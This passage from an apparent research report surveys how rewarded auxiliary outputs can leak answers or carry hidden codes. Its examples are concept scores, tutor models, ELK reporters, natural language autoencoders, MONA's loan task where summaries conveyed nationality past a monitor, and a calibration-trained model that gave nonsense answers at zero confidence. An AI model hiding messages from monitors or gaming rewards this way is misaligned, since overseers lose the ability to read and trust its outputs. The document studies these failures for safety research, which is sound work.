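One way to reduce the problem is to separate the explanations that leak from those that don't. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did so in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Their scorer tries to predict a model's answer with and without the explanation. An explanation counts as leaking if the scorer can get the answer from the explanation alone, with the original input hidden. They measure the gain in accuracy in each group and give the two groups equal weight:

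Adjusted score = ½ (gain where explanations leak + gain where they do not)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 100 lower it by 10. The ordinary average is 17 points, but the adjusted score is 5. A writer can no longer get a high score just by leaking more often. However, leaking explanations still get half the weight in the adjusted score, and the test doesn't distinguish a good reason that reveals the label from a bare statement of it. *REV* and *RORA*, which correct for text that restates the label, are meant to make this distinction through their choice of baseline.

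*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by letting the scorer, a student model, see explanations only during training. The student must then label new examples without them, so an explanation that only reveals the label of its own example doesn't help. This test is much harder to cheat, but it requires a full training run for every set of explanations, so using it as a reward takes a lot of compute.

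More recent work applies leak checks to the long reasoning that one model writes and another continues. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how much a partial chain of reasoning helps a second model, then removes the credit wherever a detector finds that the supplied part already contains the answer. For mathematics problems the detector is a set of text-matching rules, and for science and law-school admission questions it is a small language model. On hand-labelled sentences, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.70. (F1 combines the share of real leaks found and the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

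*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) instead finds the first point at which the reasoning states the answer. For competition problems with whole-number answers, a program searches for the number. For logic puzzles with many cells to fill in, a judge model also records when each correct cell first appears, because a writer can give away most of a solution without stating all of it. These methods suit models that solve problems openly, but because they search for the answer in plain words, they would miss an agreed phrase that stands for it.

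### Leakage through concept scores

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2020, explains its decisions with a list of named concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, it first scores features such as "red wing" or "hooked beak" between 0 and 1, then predicts the species from those scores alone. A person can check the scores and correct mistakes. In this report's terms, the scores are the auxiliary output, and the part that predicts the species is the scorer.

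The scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose two equally common species both have red wings, so the concept can't tell them apart. The model could score "red wing" at 0.81 for one species and 0.91 for the other. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the final predictor could use the difference to identify the species every time. A score rounded to two decimal places still has about 100 possible values, so it can carry about 6.6 bits, while a yes or no carries at most one. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that such scores could help predict a label even when the named concepts were irrelevant to it.

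This leakage matters most when someone tries to correct the model. If a person changes 0.81 to 1 because the wing is clearly red, the correction is accurate, but it erases the code and may make the prediction worse. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents leakage through fractional values, but it can also lower accuracy, because a short list of concepts rarely contains everything needed to identify the label and the extra information in the scores had been supplying what was missing.

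Work in 2025 turned from demonstrating the leakage to measuring it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, treat it as the information that the model's concept scores contain about the label beyond what the concepts themselves provide. With C for the true concepts and Ĉ for the scores, this is

I(Y; Ĉ | C)

In the bird example, knowing that the wing is red leaves one bit of uncertainty about which of the two species the bird is. The score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit. Leakage has the same form as the information term in the likelihood lift, with the true concepts as the context. That term was part of what a designer wanted, but all leakage is unwanted because people are supposed to be able to read the whole explanation from the concept names.

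Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure two kinds of leakage, in which a concept's score contains additional information about the label or about other concepts. They report that both measures are good predictors of how a model responds when someone corrects its concepts. This makes the measures useful in practice, since a user would notice that response. Both measures require correct concept labels for a set of examples, which developers don't have for free-form explanations.

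### Teachers that hand over the answer

When developers reward one model for another's success, the rewarded model may not need to encode the answer. A model acting as a tutor can tell the student model the answer directly. The tutor then earns the reward when the student answers correctly, even though the student has learned nothing.

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) give a teacher model a problem and its solution and train it to write an explanation that connects the two. Part of the reward is the log-probability that a student model assigns to the solution after reading the problem and the explanation. On its own, this part would reward the teacher for copying the solution into its explanation.

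The other part of the reward measures how plausible the explanation would be to a student without the solution. At each token, it compares the probabilities of the teacher, which sees the solution, with those of the student, which sees only the problem and the explanation so far. The reward falls as the KL divergence between them grows. If the teacher gives the answer a 99% probability of being the next token and the student gives it 0.1%, the divergence is about 6.8. If the explanation so far has raised the student's probability to 80%, the divergence is only about 0.2. The teacher can therefore state the answer with little penalty if it first writes the steps that make the answer expected.

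Averaging the divergence over the whole explanation would weaken this guard, because a divergence of 6.8 at one token adds only about 0.014 to the average over 500 tokens. Cetin and colleagues therefore also count the largest divergence at any single token, so that a long explanation can't mask a sudden answer.

The guard is weaker against encoded answers. Suppose the student considers two opening phrases equally likely, and the teacher uses one when the answer is "yes" and the other when it is "no". The divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69, and the explanation looks normal. A student with fixed weights would gain nothing from this unless it already associated the phrases with those answers. If it trained alongside the teacher, it could learn the convention, as with other hidden messages between models trained together.

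The best evidence that these teachers did more than give away answers is that their explanations worked well for training new students. Cetin and colleagues trained students on the explanations, then tested those students on mathematics and science problems without explanations. Students trained on a seven-billion-parameter teacher's explanations did better than students trained on reasoning from much larger models. The test resembles Pruthi and colleagues', in which a leaked answer does not help the student.

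Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, use a more direct penalty. Their tutor talks with a simulated student, who then attempts the problem several times. The share of correct attempts is r_sol. Judge models read the conversation and set r_ped to 1 if they approve of the teaching, or to 0 if they don't, for instance because the tutor revealed the answer. The reward is

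r = r_sol + λ (r_ped − 1)

Suppose that the student succeeds 95% of the time when the tutor gives the answer and 60% of the time when it offers only hints. With no penalty for giving the answer (λ = 0), the tutor's expected reward is 0.95 for giving it and 0.60 for hinting. With λ = 0.75, the expected reward for giving the answer falls to 0.20, while the reward for hinting stays at 0.60. Hinting becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds the difference of 0.35, which will be larger for harder problems. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues varied λ and found that stronger penalties reduced leaks but also reduced the student's success.

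This penalty is only as reliable as the judges. A tutor could break a problem into questions so easy that the student only has to do the last sum, and a judge might regard that as good teaching. Testing the student on a different problem of the same type would reduce the tutor's reward for both this and an outright leak, since neither would help much with the new problem.

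## Hidden messages to a second model

Networks trained together can develop a code even when they exchange pictures instead of words. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found such a code in CycleGAN, a method for converting images from one style to another. (Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary.) The researchers trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs.

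Each generated image has to look real to a discriminator, a further network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. It also has to let the other network recover the original. For a photograph x and a map y, the cyclic consistency loss measures how much each changes on the round trip:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

A map leaves out details such as roof colours and trees, so many different photographs share the same map. G can't recover the right photograph from an ordinary map, and the loss penalises every detail it gets wrong. If F drew the missing details visibly, the discriminator would no longer classify the map as real. Training led F to encode them in a signal too faint to notice, which lets G reconstruct the photograph while the map still looks real. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph, although the map showed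 the roof as solid grey. When the researchers raised the map's contrast, they found fine variation in areas that had looked blank.

The map is the auxiliary output here, F is the writer and G is the scorer. Chu and colleagues added noise to the maps to find out which parts G used. Fine-grained noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise did little harm, so most of the information about the photograph was in the faint, fine detail rather than in the roads and buildings a person would see.

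G had also adapted to the code. The researchers could make it produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint signal to an unrelated map, and the signal needed became weaker as training went on. This suggests that G was learning to respond to smaller and smaller changes, which a scorer with fixed weights could not do.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, encountered the same difficulty in a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose a predictor forecasts what a security camera will show in a room containing a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, so the footage looks normal, but the predictor's internal state may represent the theft. Developers train a second model, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"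 They want a direct translator, which reports what the internal state represents. But they can check answers only in cases that people understand, and in those cases a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe, does just as well.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* review 197 proposals from a contest in early 2022. Many would reward the reporter when its answers help another AI, the auxiliary model, with some task. Most commonly, the task is to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. A human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hidden the theft, so they give the auxiliary model no information about the theft. A direct translator's answers differ between the two cases and should therefore get more reward.

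Rewarding usefulness to a person instead of a second model would not work as well. According to the Alignment Research Center, a human simulator can use the predicted footage to work out what a person would say after seeing all of it. Those answers would help a person predict the footage more than the truth would, because they describe a world that behaves as the person expects.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's *ELK contest submission* is designed so that all of the predictor's understanding has to pass through the reporter. One network watches the first part of a video and answers questions about it. A second network chooses the questions and predicts the rest of the video from the answers alone. If predicting some videos requires better than human understanding, a human simulator's answers will leave out something the second network needs, and the second network will predict less accurately.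 The developers also train the reporter on answers written by people, so that it keeps using language normally. But Krakovna, Varma and Kumar acknowledge that the two networks could still pass information through the answers in a form that people can't understand.

### Two counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center judges a proposal by looking for a situation in which the proposal would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation doesn't have to be likely, so these counterexamples show what could go wrong but not how often it would.

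In the simpler counterexample to an auxiliary-model reward, the reporter hides information in its choice of wording. It can phrase the same answer in many ways, and the auxiliary model can learn what each phrasing stands for. If each of ten sentences has two equivalent phrasings, the reporter can send any of 1,024 messages (10 bits) without changing what the answers mean to a person.

When people can't tell which answers are right, the reporter can also choose its answers to encode a message. Suppose there are 20 such yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "no" 95% of the time, independently of the others. True answers are mostly predictable, so they carry only about 0.29 bits each, or 5.7 bits in all, while arbitrary answers can carry one bit each, or 20 in all. A reporter could therefore get a higher reward by ignoring the truth, and a convention for decoding the answers is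 easy to compute.

Contestants proposed two main repairs. Developers can remove differences in wording, for example by asking only questions with a few permitted answers. They can also require the answers to be consistent with each other, so the diamond can't be reported as both gone and on its pedestal. This requirement makes it much harder to use each uncertain answer as a separate signal.

The harder counterexample gets past both repairs. The reporter works out which states of the world a person would consider compatible with the footage, picks one that encodes its message, and answers every question as if that state were real. The answers are consistent and use ordinary words, and no one can refute them from the footage. The auxiliary model infers the chosen state from the answers, then decodes the message from the state. If 1,024 states are equally plausible, the choice carries 10 bits.

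Developers can easily remove some of this freedom by avoiding questions that have nothing to do with the diamond, such as questions about the far side of the moon, which a reporter could use to send messages. But they still have to ask the most important question, which is whether someone has tampered with the camera. If the tampering succeeded, the footage doesn't settle the answer, so the reporter could use its answer to encode part of a message.

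This counterexample requires the extra pessimistic assumption that it is feasible to find a plausible world that encodes a given message, and to decode the message again. Doing so might take far too much computation. The Alignment Research Center knows of no general method and instead imagines cases where it would be feasible. By contrast, it thinks messages can almost always be encoded in variations in wording or arbitrary answers. It therefore gave prizes to proposals that failed only under the extra assumption, and at most an honourable mention to those that this simpler encoding could defeat.

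### Correct feedback is not enough

The auxiliary-model reward would be unnecessary if correct feedback on ordinary questions reliably produced an honest reporter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves that such feedback can't guarantee one. The paper represents the training environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph showing which facts affect which others, what the model observes, and what determines its reward. It calls an answer honest if the model considers it the most probable, and a model robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in a given set of changes to the environment.

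According to one theorem, every robustly capable model becomes an evaluation simulator if evaluators make mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict. An evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator would accept, and is a more general version of the human simulator.

The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might label every program in the training set correctly but miss a subtle fault in a harder program. A model that learned to predict correctness and one that learned to predict the engineer's labels would behave identically in training. If the training method does not favor any robustly capable model over another, it may produce the model that predicts the labels, called an evaluation simulator.

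The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't apply to a method that favours honest models for some other reason, such as developers being able to inspect the model's internal state. The auxiliary-model reward is an attempt to provide such a reason, since it is given for useful answers as well as approved ones. The theorem doesn't directly rule out this approach, but a reporter with a code could earn that reward too.

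Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both. They leave aside models whose concepts don't correspond to human ones. Such a mismatch would probably make honest reporting harder, because it might not be clear what counts as an honest answer.

### An auxiliary model in practice

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a system very close to the contestants' most common proposal. They trained one language model, the verbalizer, to describe a single activation vector from another language model in fewer than 500 tokens. At the same time, they trained a second model, the reconstructor, to reproduce the vector from the description alone. The verbalizer's reward rises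 as the reconstructor's error falls. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Their models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

That reward does not require readable text. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score rose. In later runs, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and added a KL penalty for the verbalizer. The descriptions then stayed readable, although their writing quality declined steadily during training.

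Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden messages by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. A code in the exact wording or order should not survive such changes. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training, which is good evidence that the models were not relying on such a code. But the changes kept the meaning of each claim, so the tests could not detect a message in the choice of claims, many of which were false.

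*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) suggests that the reward may depend little on whether the descriptions are true. The experiment repeated Anthropic's method on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older model, but used false summaries written by Claude for the initial training. The resulting system explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. In the normal version, reinforcement learning made the descriptions more useful to the reconstructor but reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

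The false descriptions might have worked because they contained some truth. They usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and when Claude started a system with only the paragraph about that word, the system explained 0.67 of the variance. Alternatively, the false claims might have varied with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor learned to read, which would resemble the code in the harder counterexample. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It also used one small model and little training data, whereas in Anthropic's much larger Opus 4.6 version, about 64% of the claims about general themes were plausible.

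### Restricting and rewriting the answers

Limiting each answer to "yes" or "no" removes the choice of wording, but 20 such answers can still form about a million patterns. If consistency checks rule out all but 1,000 of them, the answers can carry about 10 bits instead of 20. That may still be enough for a useful message, and every remaining pattern would look reasonable to a person.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest penalising long answers and high-entropy answers, which are hard to predict. In the example of 20 uncertain questions, arbitrary answers use 20 bits and true ones use 5.7, so an entropy penalty would fall mostly on the arbitrary answers. The penalty works less well when the truth is itself unpredictable, because honest answers are then penalised just as much. A reporter could also keep to 5.7 bits and use them for whatever helps the auxiliary model most, whether or not it is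 true. Krakovna and colleagues accept that an entropy penalty does not solve the general problem, including the harder counterexample.

A length limit removes text that doesn't increase the reward. In another test from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, every initial description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence completely within 100 steps, probably because it used up space without helping the reconstructor. But a hidden message does help the reconstructor, so training with a length limit favors keeping the message and making it more compact.

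Krakovna and colleagues also propose a discriminator that penalises questions and answers unlike those people write. CycleGAN's networks developed a code even though it already had discriminators for its maps and photographs. A discriminator trains the model that writes the messages to make them look normal, so a code that gets past the discriminator is also harder for people to notice.

Having another model paraphrase every answer before the scorer reads it disrupts the code more directly, because the reporter can't rely on a particular phrase reaching the scorer. JPEG compression had a similar effect on the maps, but Chu and colleagues compressed them after training, when the networks could no longer adapt. If every map had been compressed during training, F might have learned a sturdier code. Anthropic also rewrote the descriptions only to measure the models, so its tests don't show what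 would happen if a verbalizer trained against a paraphraser. And since a good paraphrase preserves meaning, it would also preserve a message carried by the choice of world.

### Training for agreement

Two models that learned language from people should use ordinary words similarly, but they are unlikely to invent the same private code. The forum post *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* proposes using this difference to remove such codes. Two networks each write notes about their internal state and later read them back. The developers periodically save a copy of each network and penalise any part of a note that is improbable under either saved copy. They also penalise length, so each network should drop private passages and keep the parts that both would write.

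Joining the two networks and training them to use each other's notes would work only briefly. At first, ordinary language would help because neither network could read the other's code, but with further training they could develop a shared code. Training for similarity to saved copies slows this down, because a coded passage survives only if both networks happen to use it. But the structures that produced the code may remain inside each network, and hidden messages could return quickly once this training stops. Some ways of hiding information may also be natural enough that both networks would learn them independently.

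The post proposes tests on networks that compress pictures of faces and on agents playing simple games, but reports no results. The Alignment Research Center has a more basic objection to selecting reporters because they agree. If human simulators are easier to learn than direct translators, most of the reporters may agree on what a person would believe, so selecting for agreement could remove a private code but leave the false answers in place.

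### Cutting the reward from later steps

Another approach is to stop rewarding the writer for what happens after it writes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MONA* by training language models with reinforcement learning on two-step tasks. In one task, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always determined the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched that decision only 70% of the time. A rewritten application that secretly conveyed nationality would therefore lead to better decisions.

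With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a correct decision also reinforces the summary that came before it. With MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), each step receives only its own reward:

r_MONA = r^I + r^A

Here r^I is the immediate reward for the step, and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can consider the future but must not observe what happens after the step. In the loan task, the model's only reward for the summary is the monitor's score, so it gains nothing by using the summary to help its own later decision.

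The ordinary model made better decisions than it could have made without knowing nationality, yet its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The summaries had come to describe the same facts more or less favourably depending on nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method five times.

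The monitor does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, a sign error made the monitor reward the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed it indirectly. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The reward for the final decision was enough to produce the code, even without effective pressure to hide anything.

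Farquhar and colleagues then tried to automate the overseer's judgement. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the quality of its decision as the approval score. The summarising model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Because the decision-maker was frozen, the two models could no longer develop a code together, but the summarising model could still exploit how the decision-maker already responded to tone.

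This result matters for auxiliary-output objectives because likelihood lift also rewards a text for what a reader does with it. Under MONA, a developer could not reward a forecast for how much it helped the scorer predict the real target, and would instead have to reward it according to whether an overseer expects it to be useful. That removes the incentive for a hidden message, but also the comparison with real text that made the objective attractive. The overseer might then approve forecasts that merely sound good, as the judge model did in the dialogue experiment by Gandhi and colleagues.

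MONA also can't stop reward hacking within a single step, such as a summary that misleads the overseer. It can reduce performance too, since the model won't learn good strategies if the overseer fails to see their value. The paper's example is a famous move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, that experts at first thought was a mistake. The paper does not recommend MONA for current systems, where it favors improving the monitoring first. It presents MONA as preparation for much more capable systems.

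### Information that passes without a reward

Removing the reward for a hidden message may not stop information from passing between models. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke et al., 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's knowledge or preferences from outputs that seem unrelated to them. Earlier researchers found that a language model could acquire another model's preferences by training on number sequences the other model generated, even after they filtered out any reference to those preferences.

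Brockers and colleagues used small image classifiers, whose outputs they could separate. Each network had a class head, a final layer that identifies handwritten digits, and an auxiliary head, which produces extra numbers with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits through the class head only, then fed it random noise and recorded the numbers from its auxiliary head. They trained the student to reproduce those numbers from the same noise, without showing it a digit or a label. Then they tested the student on real digits through its own class head, which had not been trained.

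When teacher and student started with the same weights and had enough auxiliary outputs, the student came close to the teacher's accuracy. The auxiliary outputs are combinations of the values in the teacher's last hidden layer, which has learned to represent digits. By matching enough of these outputs on enough noise inputs, the student can recover much of the same representation, even though no reward depends on whether it learns anything about digits.

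Transfer depended mainly on whether the output heads of the two networks were compatible. The researchers gave parts of the student new random weights before training:

| Part of the student with new random weights | Effect on digit recognition |
|---|---|
| One or both hidden layers | Weaker, but transfer returned with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Much weaker |
| Class head | No better than guessing |

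The student could even use a different type of network, as long as it had matching heads and a similar capacity to learn. Accuracy also depended on the amount of training data. With a single auxiliary output and millions of noise samples per pass through the data, students reached about 83% at best. With only 1,000 samples, adding auxiliary outputs stopped improving accuracy at about 29%, compared with 10% for guessing.

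This kind of transfer requires the scorer to learn from the writer's outputs, so it can't happen while the scorer's weights stay fixed. It is more of a concern when both models are trained and started as copies of the same language model, because their output layers are then identical at the start. The experiments don't show how strong the effect would be in that case. A language model uses the same output layer for its forecasts and everything else it writes, so researchers can't vary the two heads separately as they did with the digits.

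## Confidence reports and capped losses

Forecasts, explanations and notes can easily carry a code, whereas a stated confidence is a single number that a program can compare with what happened. It therefore looks like a much safer auxiliary output to reward. Developers want such numbers because ordinary training tends to make models overconfident. A reward for correct answers alone gives the same credit to a lucky guess as to a careful derivation, and none for admitting doubt. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen3-8B with such a reward raised its average confidence on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but its overconfidence grew.

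### Rewarding an honest number

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p gets the highest expected score by reporting p. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Let q be the reported probability, and let a be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two best-known strictly proper rules are

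Brier score: −(q − a)²

Log score: a ln q + (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being correct. If the model reports 0.7, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49), or −0.21. If it reports 0.5 or 0.9, the expected score is −0.25. In general, if the chance of being correct is p and the model reports q, the expected score is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)², so misreporting lowers the expected score by the square of the difference between q and p.

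This guarantee applies to a fixed event, but a model that writes both an answer and a confidence also determines the event, which is that its answer is correct. Under the Brier score alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, reported with 70% confidence, earns −0.21 on average. Deliberate nonsense reported with an accurate confidence of zero earns 0, the highest possible score, even though it is useless.

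Every strictly proper rule has a version of this weakness. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) states the standard result that an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of p, so its graph lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. The expected score is −p(1 − p) for the Brier score and −H(p) for the log score, where H is the entropy. Both are zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between, so an honest model scores as well when it is certain its answer is wrong as when it is certain its answer is right, and scores worse whenever it is unsure.

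### Adding a reward for the right answer

The natural fix is to add 1 to the reward for a correct answer. With the Brier score, the expected reward for an honest report becomes p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. With the log score, the expected reward becomes p − H(p), which does not always rise with p.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Brier alone | Brier plus 1 if correct | Log plus 1 if correct |
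|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate nonsense) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, the expected reward is negative when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is below about 0.65. A model whose best answer falls below that threshold therefore gains by deliberately giving a wrong one. The rule also ranks weak answers in the wrong order, since an answer with a 10% chance of being correct earns more on average than one with a 30% chance.

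Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove when the repair works. At any confidence p, the score for a wrong answer must not exceed the score for a correct one by more than the bonus for a correct answer. For the Brier score the gap is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1. For the log score it is ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough. Raising the bonus to 5 would limit the problem to answers with less than about a 2% chance of being correct.

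The relative weight of the correctness bonus and the scoring rule matters even when the rule is bounded. If a developer doubles the Brier score and keeps the bonus at 1, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), and nonsense earns more than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to rewards whose bonus depends on the stated confidence. If the rule is proper, the only other requirement is that a correct answer earn at least as much as a wrong one at confidences close to zero. This is enough because the expected reward is convex, so its slope is lowest at the left end, and if it doesn't fall there, it can't fall further along the curve.

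The log score fails this test because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. An unlimited penalty for confident errors does not cause this failure. For example, one of Tan and colleagues' rules gives a reward of c for a correct answer at confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The penalty for an error grows without limit as c approaches 1, but the expected reward for honesty, p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), always rises with p.

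They also connect these rules to a quiz that penalizes errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold set in advance. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct is above 75%. Suppose there is one such quiz for every threshold from 0 to 1, and the model enters all those below its stated confidence. If the quizzes count equally, the total is the rule just described. If they are weighted in proportion to 1 − t, so that lower thresholds count for more, the total is the Brier score plus 1 for a correct answer, up to a constant factor. A model that answers nonsense at zero confidence skips every quiz and scores 0. An honest model enters only the quizzes in which it expects to gain, so its expected total can't be lower than that.

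### What trained models did

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. After reasoning, the model gave an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. To measure expected calibration error, where zero is perfect, they grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers.

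| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier only, for analysis and confidence | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |

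Adding the Brier score to the correctness reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy was nearly the same (72.7% compared with 72.9%). The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar datasets, where the average calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

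The run with the Brier score alone is a plain case of reward hacking. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly before training, but afterward it wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its Brier score and calibration error were both perfect, so a developer who monitored only calibration would have seen nothing wrong.

The evidence on whether the log score leads to hacking is mixed. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next one. With the log score, it declined to predict nearly every time and its accuracy fell to zero, while the Brier version reached 34.4%. However, the prompt included the option of answering −1 with zero confidence, so the model didn't have to discover the exploit. On HotpotQA, where the prompt didn't mention this option, Damani and colleagues saw no sign of hacking. They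 suspect that hacking depends on the data and the size of the model.

Average accuracy may be a poor way to detect deliberate errors. A model that gives up only on questions it would rarely get right loses little accuracy. If a fifth of the questions have a 10% chance of a correct answer, abandoning all of them lowers accuracy by two points. The log version scored 2.6 points below the Brier version, and that gap could include some deliberate errors or none. The HotpotQA test also seems to have used questions with both relevant paragraphs present, where a model has less reason to give up.

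Tan and colleagues looked for this selective behaviour when training on HotpotQA and two large sets of mathematics problems. They report that it can arise on these practical datasets when the reward permits it, and that rewards which pass their test resist it. The theoretical weakness therefore matters outside toy tasks, although a permissive reward doesn't always lead to the behaviour.

Ma and colleagues raise a different objection to joint rewards, including Damani and colleagues' version with the Brier score. On the competition problems, that version improved calibration but gave noticeably lower accuracy than training for correctness alone. This result is consistent with the theorem, which identifies the best policy but doesn't cover how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues argue that in an overconfident model, confidence and correctness tend to rise together, so an update that favours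 correct answers also raises confidence, even though calibration requires lowering it.

To solve this, they reward the two parts of the output separately. The reasoning and answer receive only the correctness reward, and the tokens that state the confidence receive only the calibration reward. They also compare the confidence with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same problem, which is less noisy than a single result. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and beat Damani and colleagues' method by 4.3%. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

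Separate rewards also remove the direct incentive to give deliberately nonsensical answers, because the calibration reward no longer reinforces the choice of answer. It may still affect the answer indirectly, since the same network produces the answer and the confidence report. In a similar arrangement, shown in the last row of the table, the model remained accurate even though the reward had no term for correctness. Its calibration was worse than with the joint reward, perhaps because the model was already very overconfident before this training.

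### How a cap rewards exaggeration

Likelihood lift is a difference between two log scores, so a writer whose text moves the scorer's probabilities towards the true ones raises its expected reward. Ranard's main measure, clipLL₂, sets a minimum of −2 on each token's log-probability. This keeps a few very unlikely tokens from dominating the average, but it also makes the scoring rule improper.

When an event has a 10% chance, an honest report would score ln 0.1, or −2.30, if the event happened, but the floor raises this to −2. If the event doesn't happen, the honest report scores ln 0.9, or −0.105. Its expected score is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × (−0.105) = −0.295. A report of 0% also scores −2 if the event happens, but scores 0 if it doesn't, for an expected score of −0.200. With two outcomes, reporting 0% for the less likely one gives a higher expected score than an honest report as long as its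 chance p is below about 31%, where the entropy H(p) equals 2p.

Under this floor, a report of zero therefore means that the event is less than about 31% likely, not that it is impossible, and a reader can't tell a 2% chance from a 25% one. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) explains that what a report means under a scoring rule depends on the range of beliefs for which that report is the best choice.

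The effect is stronger when there are many possibilities, as there are for the next token in a formula. Suppose ten symbols are equally likely and the scorer correctly gives each a probability of 0.1. It then gets the lowest possible score, −2, whichever symbol comes next. If a writer leads the scorer to split its probability evenly among any three of the ten, it scores −1.10 three times in ten and −2 otherwise, for an average of −1.73. The writer gains 0.27 on that token without any information about the answer.

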